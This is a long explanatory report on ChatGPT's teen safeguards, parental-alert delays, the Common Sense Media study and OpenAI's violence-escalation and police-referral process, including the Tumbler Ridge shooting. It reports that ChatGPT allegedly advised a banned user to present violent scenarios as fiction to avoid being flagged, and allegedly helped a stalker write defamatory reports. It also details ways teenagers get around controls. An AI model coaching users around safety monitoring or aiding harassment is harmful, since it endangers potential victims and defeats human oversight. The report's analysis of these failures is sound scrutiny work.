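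Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reported that OpenAI was beginning a global release that day and expected to complete it within two weeks, or by about 1 September. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) added that the release covered free and paid personal plans, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September. An Australian teenager might therefore have waited three weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens* gave the same Australian date but quoted a vaguer timeline from the company, which said it was expanding access "over the coming weeks".

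OpenAI published no daily coverage figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate the account-days for this release. If coverage had grown evenly over the two weeks, the average eligible teenager would have waited seven days. The wait was less serious than in the invented example because ChatGPT already had parental alerts for self-harm and other teen protections. The new safeguards included alerts about eating disorders, more frequent break reminders, a warning before some image uploads, and stricter rules against the chatbot calling itself a friend.

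Different additions may have reached the same account on different days. Common Sense Media describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for an account, not a separate app or model. When its testers resumed work on 25 August, a week after the announcement, they first confirmed that their accounts had the new version. Otherwise, they might have blamed ChatGPT for Teens for the behaviour of accounts that didn't have it yet.

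The release seems to have finished by early December. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the version as available to eligible teen accounts on free and paid personal plans and no longer mentions a gradual release. The page gives no completion date, and the release notes from mid-August to the end of October contain no entry for the launch. A family checking whether an account had the new protections on, say, 27 August would need that account's own records.

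Users whose accounts are eligible for age prediction can currently check under Settings > Account > Age whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18. New teen users may also see introductory screens, and if an updated prediction moves someone into the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. These signs show which version the account is in, but not whether each protection in that version is working.

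### The October limits on violence and weapons

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further restrictions, some for teenagers and some for everyone. In April, it had said that it trained ChatGPT to distinguish news, fiction and history from conversations moving towards real threats. The new limits also cover questions that seem harmless.

| Change | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how attackers got them | Everyone |
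| More cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence | Everyone |
| Automatic ending of chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and temporary pauses for repeated cases | Everyone |
| Restrictions on practical information about weapons and security systems, even with no sign of violent intent | Teenagers |
| A notice to parents when OpenAI pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence | Parents with a linked account |

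*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the limits, people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers can still get help with preventing violence or finding a trusted adult.

OpenAI promised to begin "in the next few weeks" but did not say when it would finish. Its wording about teenagers was even less definite. Constantin wrote that ChatGPT "will stop" giving them practical information about weapons, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog post, quotes the company as "working to apply" the stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18. That work could take a long time, and a reader of the news report would not have known that it might still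 be unfinished.

By early December, the notices to parents about paused accounts were the only one of the five changes with a public sign of release, and OpenAI was still releasing them gradually. This suggests that OpenAI had begun pausing accounts for at least some teenagers.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a start date for the other limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, a site that collects the company's posts, lists no post between 5 and 16 November announcing that they had gone live, and the help page for ChatGPT for Teens didn't mention them in early December. They may still have been live, because OpenAI can change how a model answers without announcing it. But the company had told Android users which app version would display their images at full width, and it could have given families a date for the weapons limits just as easily.

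A user can test whether the new limit has reached an account, but the results are hard to interpret. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a past attack before November could ask the same question again. A much shorter answer would suggest that the limit had reached the account, but chatbot answers vary from one attempt to the next, and ChatGPT already refused some questions about violence. If a teenager asks how a common door alarm works and gets a detailed explanation, the limit may not have reached the account, or the system may have classified the teenager as an adult or the information as harmless. Checking the age setting can help rule out an age error. If a parent runs many such tests with violent questions, a system that looks for repeated discussion of violence might pause the account.

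## When a released safeguard is not yet active on an account

ChatGPT's parental alerts can take a few hours to start working after a family links its accounts. Few outsiders knew about the wait until October 2026, when OpenAI cited it to dispute a study in which more than a dozen linked accounts produced no alerts.

### From invitation to alert

Either the parent or the teenager can start the link by inviting the other by email or text message. Once the other person accepts, the teenager's name appears in the parent's settings under "Family members", and alerts are on by default.

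The link between a parent's account and a teenager's takes effect only after OpenAI runs several checks on the parent's identity, according to a company representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The representative said the checks can take several hours but are often much faster, and that they keep OpenAI from connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to someone who means harm.

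After that, each alert goes through three steps, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, from early August 2026. Software detects messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation.

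OpenAI's target is to complete these three steps within one hour of the teenager's message. The company's head of youth and families called this an aim in August, and by October the representative called it a commitment. The hour doesn't include the time a new link takes to become active. If a teenager writes just after linking, and OpenAI holds the alert for three hours until the link is active and then uses its full hour, the parent will receive the alert four hours after the message.

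The August help page did not mention the activation delay. A mother who read it and linked her son's account that week could reasonably have expected alerts to work as soon as he accepted. When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the October study, it disclosed the delay and put it at about three hours. It then updated the page, and by 28 October it was telling parents that alerts could take "up to a few hours" to become active. The change doesn't show whether the delay was new or OpenAI had left it out of the earlier page.

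### A message sent during the wait

None of these versions of the help page explains what happens to a message that a teenager sends before the link is active. OpenAI tells parents only that it may be a few hours before notifications "can be sent", which fits two different systems. In one, detection and review start at once, and OpenAI holds any alert until the identity checks are done. In the other, OpenAI starts checking messages for reasons to alert a parent only once the link is active, and never checks earlier ones. In the invented case of the mother who linked accounts at 19:10, the first system would send her an alert soon after 22:30 about what her son wrote at 20:40. The second would send nothing unless he raised the subject again.

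OpenAI's security argument justifies holding an alert but not discarding it. The company has good reason to confirm who an adult is before telling them about a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Its own staff don't need that confirmation to read a flagged chat, which they already do for other reasons. If the checks fail, OpenAI can delete the alert without sending it.

The October study contains conflicting hints about which system OpenAI uses. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours, and their parent accounts never received an alert. This suggests that early messages are lost, but only if the testers kept the accounts linked and continued to watch for alerts, because alerts stop when either person unlinks. In an earlier test, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure. If the testers had started writing right after linking, the alert could have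 been held, but a slow review could also explain the delay. OpenAI could settle the question by stating on its help page which system it uses.

A three-hour wait may matter because parents don't link accounts at random times. Some probably do it on the evening they find a worrying note or get a call from the school, and for those families the first hours may be among the most dangerous. If a crisis were equally likely at any time in the year after linking, the chance of its falling in the first three hours would be only 1 in 2,920, or about 0.03 per cent.

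### The Common Sense Media study

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its study on 7 October 2026. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts. They sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

In one part of the study, testers tried to find out how much a teenager has to disclose before a parent hears about it. They created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, divided them evenly among four fictional teenagers, and linked each account to a parent account before starting a conversation.

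| Persona | Crisis | Course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Amara, 14 | Suicide | Begins with a breakup and moves on to requests for a plan to end her life; she lives with an abusive father |
| Priya, 13 | Self-harm | Asks how to injure herself more seriously, then disguises the question as a school project and as cooking |
| Vivian, 17 | Restricted eating | Wants support for a strict diet before a competition and mentions fainting and palpitations |
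| Elise, 16 | Purging | Describes a year of purging and how she hides it from her family |

The conversations lasted under five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 45 minutes or, for two of the personas, an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that this part of the study used 607 prompts. None of the accounts produced an alert.

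The Institute did receive four alerts from accounts that it used for longer. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 541 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, from another linked account registered to a 13-year-old. That account produced one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

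The Tech Times UK headline figure of two alerts from 450 prompts sounds worse than it is. Nobody would want 251 separate alerts about one teenager, and the prompts covered many conditions, including some that OpenAI had never said would lead to an alert. The Institute didn't publish how many separate crises led to an alert or how quickly, which would be more useful to know.

Of the alerts that did arrive, the later two didn't include the time of the worrying conversation, so a father reading one of these emails at midnight couldn't tell whether his daughter had written the message ten minutes earlier or at lunchtime. OpenAI sent no further alerts as the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued.

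When no alert goes out, the teenager's main protection is the chatbot's answer. The Institute put the same 201 crisis prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch, and the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Among answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88 to 77 per cent. Answers that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI disputes the decline, saying its aggregated data show that it displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during the period.

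### Slower alerts in 2025

A Washington Post columnist tested the parental controls in the week of their release and received an alert 24 hours after a dangerous conversation, according to the Greek outlet LiFO's account of his column. Common Sense Media ran its own test that November. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that alerts took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and that some never came.

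| Test | Time until an alert |
|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | 24 hours |
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | 24 to more than 48 hours, sometimes none |
| The Institute's long test, July–August 2026 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first disclosure |
| The Institute's long test, August–September 2026 | Within an hour, twice |
| The Institute's new accounts, 2026 | None |

The most recent alerts to arrive were the fastest, which may reflect a real improvement, but there were very few alerts. A three-hour activation delay can't explain why the alert in the columnist's test took 24 hours. Either activation took much longer in 2025, or OpenAI was slow to detect the conversation, review it or deliver the alert.

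### OpenAI's objection and the Institute's reply

OpenAI told Engadget that most of the testing might have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. A spokesperson was more definite in an NPR report carried by KJZZ, saying that the testers had not waited long enough. By November, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company was again writing that this "may have" happened, and added that if so, the tests would not establish whether alerts work as designed.

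The objection that a safeguard was not yet active could apply to much of the test on new accounts, but it can't apply to most of the study. New accounts received 607 of more than 4,000 prompts, about 15 per cent. The long tests ran for weeks, much longer than any activation period of a few hours. ChatGPT can also name a hotline whether or not a parent has linked an account.

OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed the alerts. The article doesn't explain what the issue was, when it occurred or how many families it affected. If there was an issue, it may also have delayed alerts to real parents, and waiting longer after linking would not have helped them.

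In one of its two replies, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the Institute said it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen version's features were fully launched. This doesn't answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still be inactive on a new account. It also fits poorly with the Institute's finding that alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September, 23 days after OpenAI announced them and 16 days after the second round of testing began.

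The Institute's better reply is that several of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) also reports that some accounts were within the three-hour window and others were not. The Institute hasn't published how many were in each group, or how long each account had been linked when its conversation began. If testers linked an account at noon, finished the conversation by one o'clock and left it linked until five, the link lasted five hours, but every message was sent during the three-hour wait. A missing alert on that account would show that OpenAI lost the messages or failed to act on them later, but not that an active alert had failed.

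The eating-disorder alerts began on 10 September, which raises a similar problem because half of the new accounts are Vivian's and Elise's. If testers ran any of those conversations before that date, the alert did not yet exist. The Institute does not date each conversation, but one of its screenshots, from a free linked account registered to a 16-year-old, is from 17 September. In that conversation, ChatGPT assured the tester that it would not contact her parents.

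The study is also limited because the Institute tested only from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, left out voice mode and group chats, and did not measure how often its scorers agreed with one another.

The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* notes that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the Institute. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) adds that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", although one would expect such funding to make its verdict milder. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for regulation, and it sponsored Adam's Law, the California law that the study used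 as its standard for ChatGPT's alerts.

### Three explanations for the missing alerts

The new accounts may have produced no alerts because their links were not yet active, because the system weighs an account's history, or because detection or review failed. More than one of these could be true.

An activation delay could explain what testers saw on accounts they used within three hours of linking, but not on any accounts that were already active when their conversations began.

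The Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single message is, because all four alerts came from accounts that had already received many prompts about sensitive topics. OpenAI might have a reason to build the system this way, since a pattern over several weeks is stronger evidence than one message and would produce fewer false alarms. But a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time would get less protection than one who has mentioned it for a month.

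However, the study's own dates weaken this explanation. The suicide alert after the launch is dated 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had only days of history unless the testers had already been using it. Before the launch, the first alert came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure, so that account had little history of crisis messages, though it may have contained other chats. The Institute also warns that a teenager with months of ordinary homework chats may be no better protected than one with a new account, but it didn't report testing an account with that kind of history.

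Detection or review could also have failed. Priya's questions about cooking might look harmless to someone who sees only part of the conversation. In Amara's case, a careful reviewer might instead decide that an alert would put her in more danger, because she lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI has not said that this happened, and such a decision wouldn't explain the lack of alerts for the other three personas.

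The study can't separate these explanations because the two sets of accounts differed in several ways. The accounts that produced alerts had older links, more history and paid subscriptions, while the new accounts had recent links, no history and free subscriptions. OpenAI's help page doesn't tie alerts to a subscription, but a fair test would still use the same subscription for both sets.

### A test that could separate them

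A better test would vary the age of the link and the account's history independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five groups of accounts that all send the same explicit messages about suicide.

| Link and earlier chats | If only activation matters | If only history matters | If detection or review is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked an hour ago, no earlier chats | No prompt alert | No alert | Few or none |
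| Linked a week ago, no earlier chats | Alert | No alert | Few or none |
| Linked a week ago, a month of homework chats | Alert | No alert | Few or none |
| Linked a week ago, a month of chats about distress | Alert | Alert | Few or none |
| Linked an hour ago, a month of chats about distress | No prompt alert | Alert | Few or none |

Testers would build up the chat history before linking the accounts, so that no alert could go out early. The most informative comparison is between accounts with an old link and no history and accounts with a new link and a month of distressed chats. If alerts come only from the first group, activation is the problem. If they come only from the second, the problem is history. If they come only from accounts with both an old link and a month of distressed chats, activation and history both matter.

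Ten accounts in each group would make 50. All should have the same subscription and registered age, and a parent with a confirmed phone number and email address. The script should describe a supportive parent, so reviewers have no reason to withhold an alert. Because OpenAI may have fewer reviewers at night or at weekends, testers should spread each group's conversations across the week in the same way. They should then keep the accounts linked and watch for alerts for at least a week. Late alerts from accounts linked an hour before the conversation would show that OpenAI holds early messages and reviews them later.

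Even this test couldn't distinguish a classifier that missed a message from a reviewer who dismissed it. OpenAI would have to release its records of each conversation to show which had happened. OpenAI could also give the test accounts special treatment if it knew them beforehand. To prevent this, the testers could leave a list of the accounts with a third party and have it given to OpenAI after the test.

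Such a test would leave reviewers less time for real crises, because they would also be reading 50 invented ones. Running only a few conversations a day would keep the extra work small. OpenAI could also run the test itself and publish the results, but outsiders would then have to trust its report.

### Teenagers without a link

A teenager whose parent has not linked an account still gets ChatGPT's teen version, but without alerts. The teenager also has to set up any quiet hours or study hours alone. The Institute recommends that OpenAI either require a link or create another form of notification for these teenagers.

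Requiring a link would cover more teenagers, but it would harm some of them. A girl in Amara's position might stop using ChatGPT, or register as an adult, to keep her father from finding out. Notifying someone else, perhaps a school counsellor or a relative she chooses, seems better for her. OpenAI already offers adults a similar feature, Trusted Contact, which lets them choose someone OpenAI can notify about a serious risk of suicide.

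### Teenagers registered as adults

A teenager who gives a false date of birth can end up in the adult version, where parental alerts aren't available. Age prediction should catch these users. To test it, the Institute created several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them to write as young teenagers for seven days, during and after school hours. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats and mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents to drive them.

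The users also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, and in one case correctly stated the user's age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A parent who saw such an answer might well conclude that the teen protections were on.

According to The News International, OpenAI replied that it requires further checks before deciding a user's age and offers some protection in the meantime. It makes sense not to rely on a single statement, since adults joke and teachers paste in their pupils' work. A week of consistent evidence is harder to dismiss, especially as OpenAI says ChatGPT defaults to the teen version when it has too little information.

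The result is also worse than the error rate in the Wall Street Journal's report would suggest. If the system independently missed 12 per cent of minors, it would miss three out of three only about once in 580 tries. Perhaps the system needs more than a week to judge a new account, in which case this is another activation delay. Or perhaps the testers, who averaged about 140 prompts a day, didn't behave much like teenagers. OpenAI's help page tells adults who verify their age to allow up to an hour for their accounts to update, but OpenAI doesn't publish how long a teenager might remain in the adult version.

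### Settings that a teenager can get around

Some controls are active on the account but easy to avoid. The Institute found that a teenager could get around quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could prevent this by using the time zone in the parent's settings.

Study hours are weaker still. During the scheduled period, the app adds "@study" to the teenager's messages, which makes ChatGPT guide the student through a problem instead of solving it. If the teenager deletes it once, ChatGPT gives ordinary answers for the rest of the chat, and in the Institute's tests it then completed every assignment. OpenAI accurately describes study hours as a setting for how new chats start, but a parent who schedules them for six to eight every evening probably expects more than that.

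The simplest way around these controls is to stop using the linked account. Consumer Reports notes that teenagers can sign up with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. In October 2025, the Washington Post columnist got past the controls in five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. OpenAI tells the parent if a teenager unlinks the accounts, but not if the teenager leaves them linked and opens another one. The parent's settings page then still shows alerts as on for an account the teenager no longer uses.

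## When a danger is detected but the response procedure is not ready

A parental alert is one form of escalation. Escalation means passing a flagged conversation to human reviewers and, if it meets certain criteria, to a parent, an emergency service or the police. When a ChatGPT user seems likely to hurt somebody else, OpenAI's staff have to decide whether the case is serious enough to report to the police. In June 2025 they decided that one such case was not, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

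### From automated flag to police referral

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it detects danger in chats and decides how to respond. Its software looks for signs of danger using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained reviewers read each flagged chat in light of the user's earlier behaviour, and a small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

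| Step | What can take time | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | A worrying pattern may emerge only over many chats | How high to set the threshold |
| Human review | The chat waits in a queue | Whether it is fiction, anger or a plan |
| Account ban | The user may appeal | Whether to close the user's other accounts, and whether to reverse the ban |
| Investigation | Staff gather context and consult experts | How likely violence is, and how soon |
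| Police referral | Staff find the right police force, often abroad | Whether the case meets the criteria, and what to send |

OpenAI aims to cut off access as soon as it finds an offence that justifies a ban. It gave a target time for parental alerts but not for the other steps.

OpenAI can ban a user for violating its policies, but it refers a user to law enforcement only when there is evidence that somebody is in imminent danger. Most bans for violence therefore happen without a referral. Such a ban alerts the user that OpenAI has noticed and ends OpenAI's view of what they write on that account, without informing anyone who could visit them.

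### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

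She then used a second account. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* relays findings that Mother Jones published in September 2026. She had reportedly discussed attacking a famous shopping mall on the first account. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would never flag her again. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but it missed her.

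On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. The company found her second account only after her name became public, and told the police about that too.

OpenAI met Canadian ministers on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. She said that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June that met the threshold for a referral, but that under its revised criteria the company would refer the account "if it were discovered today". She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning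 users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Families of the victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 29 April, according to The Straits Times' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*. British Columbia sued in September. The province alleges that the company could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI differ in important ways.

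| | OpenAI's account | The Wall Street Journal's reporting | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff read the chats | Review found no credible and imminent planning | Some employees saw a sign of potential real-world violence | Safety staff found a credible and imminent threat |
| The decision | The company considered a referral and decided against it | Leaders declined after some staff urged them to alert police | Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team |
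| The reason | The case did not meet the criteria | Only the company's explanation | Leaders wanted to hide how much violent conversation ChatGPT hosts and protect a stock market listing |

If employees saw only potential violence, the leaders may have applied the rule correctly, and the rule was too strict. But if they judged the threat both credible and imminent, the leaders broke the company's own rule. The complaint that makes this stronger claim cites the Journal's article, so it isn't independent evidence of what the employees thought. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes a more specific allegation, that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. That allegation doesn't settle whether they thought the threat was imminent, but their written notes from June 2025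 probably would.

The chats should soon be easier to judge, because on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed. She set their release for 8 December, with limited redactions such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her ruling that a central issue is how ChatGPT answered somebody who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI did not release parental alerts until September 2025, so staff could not have used one that June.

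OpenAI says in its defence that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. Infobae attributes these figures to a single account, but the period includes the June ban, so they may combine both accounts. The lack of any mention of the school also matters less under the revised criteria, which don't require a user to name a target.

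### When the criteria changed

O'Leary gave no date for the change, but she wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", which suggests the second half of 2025. The revised criteria allow for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. For example, staff could now refer a user who says he wants to shoot his classmates and shows that he has a gun, even if he never says when.

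If the revised criteria took effect in November 2025, OpenAI had been applying them to new cases for about three months before the shooting. The company did not say in its February letter or its April account of the procedure whether staff had also applied them to accounts banned earlier. It did not refer the June account before the attack. Perhaps the new criteria weren't ready, or nobody looked at the account again, or somebody did and still decided against a referral. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing when the criteria took effect and when anyone last opened the June case.

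The claim that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today is also hard to check, because everyone who reads those chats now knows what the user did. A fairer test would give reviewers a batch of less well-known cases from June 2025, including some that later proved dangerous, without telling them the outcomes. The results would show how many more referrals the revised criteria produce and how many of those are mistakes.

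### Going back over old cases

New review criteria don't automatically apply to closed cases. In a typical review system, a flag opens a case and a reviewer's decision closes it. When the criteria change, reviewers apply the new ones to the next case in the queue. A banned account produces no new messages to flag, so its case stays closed unless someone reopens it. For a person whom OpenAI banned in June, the activation delay of the new criteria lasts until someone does.

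OpenAI doesn't publish how many accounts it bans for violence, but suppose, for illustration, that it banned 20,000 in the year before the change and that a reviewer needs 15 minutes to reread each case. The review would take 5,000 hours, or about three months of full-time work for ten people. During that time, they wouldn't be reading new flags, which are more likely to concern something about to happen.

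A much smaller review could cover only the cases in which an employee recommended a referral and was overruled. If there were 200 of these and each took an hour, five people could finish in a week. By the Journal's account, the Tumbler Ridge case would have been among them. This review would miss dangerous users whom the first reviewer dismissed under the old criteria. To find some of those, OpenAI could use software to rescore the old chats and ask people to read only the most worrying. That works only if the company has kept the chats, and storing banned users' conversations for a year or more creates privacy risks.

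A reviewer also can't establish that a danger is imminent by rereading alone. A threat made in June is weak evidence of what somebody intends in December, so the reviewer would need newer information, starting with whether the person has opened another account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a successful search would have found the second account and whatever she was writing there.

One of the lawsuits, filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old survivor, alleges that OpenAI made it easy for banned users to return. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, the complaint cites an OpenAI help article that allegedly told people with deactivated accounts they could register again immediately with another email address or a sub-address, which is an existing address with a tag added that still delivers to the same inbox. OpenAI could detect a banned user's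 sub-address by removing the tag and comparing the rest with its list of banned users. Mother Jones does not report how Van Rootselaar registered her second account, and OpenAI declined to comment on specific allegations in the suit.

The small review seems clearly worth doing whenever a company loosens its referral criteria, because it takes little work and the company's employees have already picked out the cases. The full review is harder to justify unless the small one turns up several people who are still dangerous.

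### An account restored after review

Human review can also end with a user getting an account back. In April 2026, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former partner's delusions and helped him write dozens of defamatory reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

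Her complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended it, then restored it after a human review. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. The company allegedly called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to investigate, but never followed up. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was free again after a procedural error. When she sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing her filing.

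If these allegations are accurate, the restoration may still have been reasonable at the time. People who write thrillers or study terrorism need a way to reverse a mistaken ban, and the available accounts don't show what the reviewer saw. It's harder to defend leaving the case closed after November, when OpenAI had a report from someone who knew him.

Suppose that of 10,000 users flagged for violence, 100 are really dangerous. People report 20 of those 100 to the company, along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless users. A flagged user whom nobody has reported has about a 0.8 per cent chance of being dangerous. For a user with both a flag and a report, the chance is 20 in 119, or about 17 per cent. A company that keeps abuse reports and automated flags in separate queues can't use this difference. If a reviewer closed a case before the report arrived, that decision shouldn't stop the company from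 reopening it, because the reviewer had less evidence.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. This seems to be a large increase. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a later Wall Street Journal report, puts the usual number in mid-2025 at about 15 to 30 a year. Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many.

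The new criteria may not have caused the increase. OpenAI may also have had more users, better detection or more reviewers, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. One user could account for several referrals if OpenAI wrote to several police forces.

In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) notes that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved or give totals for earlier quarters. It also left out how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, and how many users or conversations it had screened. It did not say how long the referrals took or whether any came from old cases.

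OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. The case is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest, but this referral isn't one of the 200.

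The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It may be the case described in bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by the German newspaper Bild. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company informed the FBI, which told investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. Every step of the escalation seems to have worked, though the article doesn't say how long after the first threat OpenAI informed the FBI.

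OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, the number of bans or the share of referrals that turned out to be mistaken.

### Objections to a lower threshold

According to Mint, OpenAI's staff argued about the threshold for notifying the police at a meeting on about ten cases in the summer of 2025. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted more privacy for users. The company has also warned that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

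At the meeting, staff discussed a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting, and whom OpenAI had reported. They also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates for hours at a time, and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as employees know, he hasn't attacked anyone. A reporting threshold that excludes a gun and a map of the school seems too high. Supporters of a high threshold could say that the company was right to spare him a police visit, but a person can be dangerous without ever attacking anyone.

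A lower threshold will produce more false alarms, as it does with suicide detection, but the burden looks small at the current scale. Even if nine in ten of the third-quarter referrals concerned people who posed no danger, that would be about 180 mistaken referrals on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The objection would be much stronger at 20,000 referrals a quarter, and police might also start to ignore them. A company can limit the harm with milder measures in less serious cases, such as the alerts that OpenAI sends to linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

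The lack of privacy could also make users less honest. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes many users' anger when OpenAI disclosed that it reviewed chats and could report threats to the police. Someone with violent thoughts who fears being reported might hide them or switch to an unmonitored chatbot, and lose the chance to be persuaded to get help. Clear public criteria for reporting would reassure people who are only angry or writing fiction, but would also help a determined attacker avoid being reported.

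The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objected that OpenAI had given investigators only his client's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a user who was responding to a chatbot's suggestions in a role-play may look like someone planning alone. OpenAI could send both sides of the relevant conversation, which would disclose more private material about the user and show the police how ChatGPT behaved.

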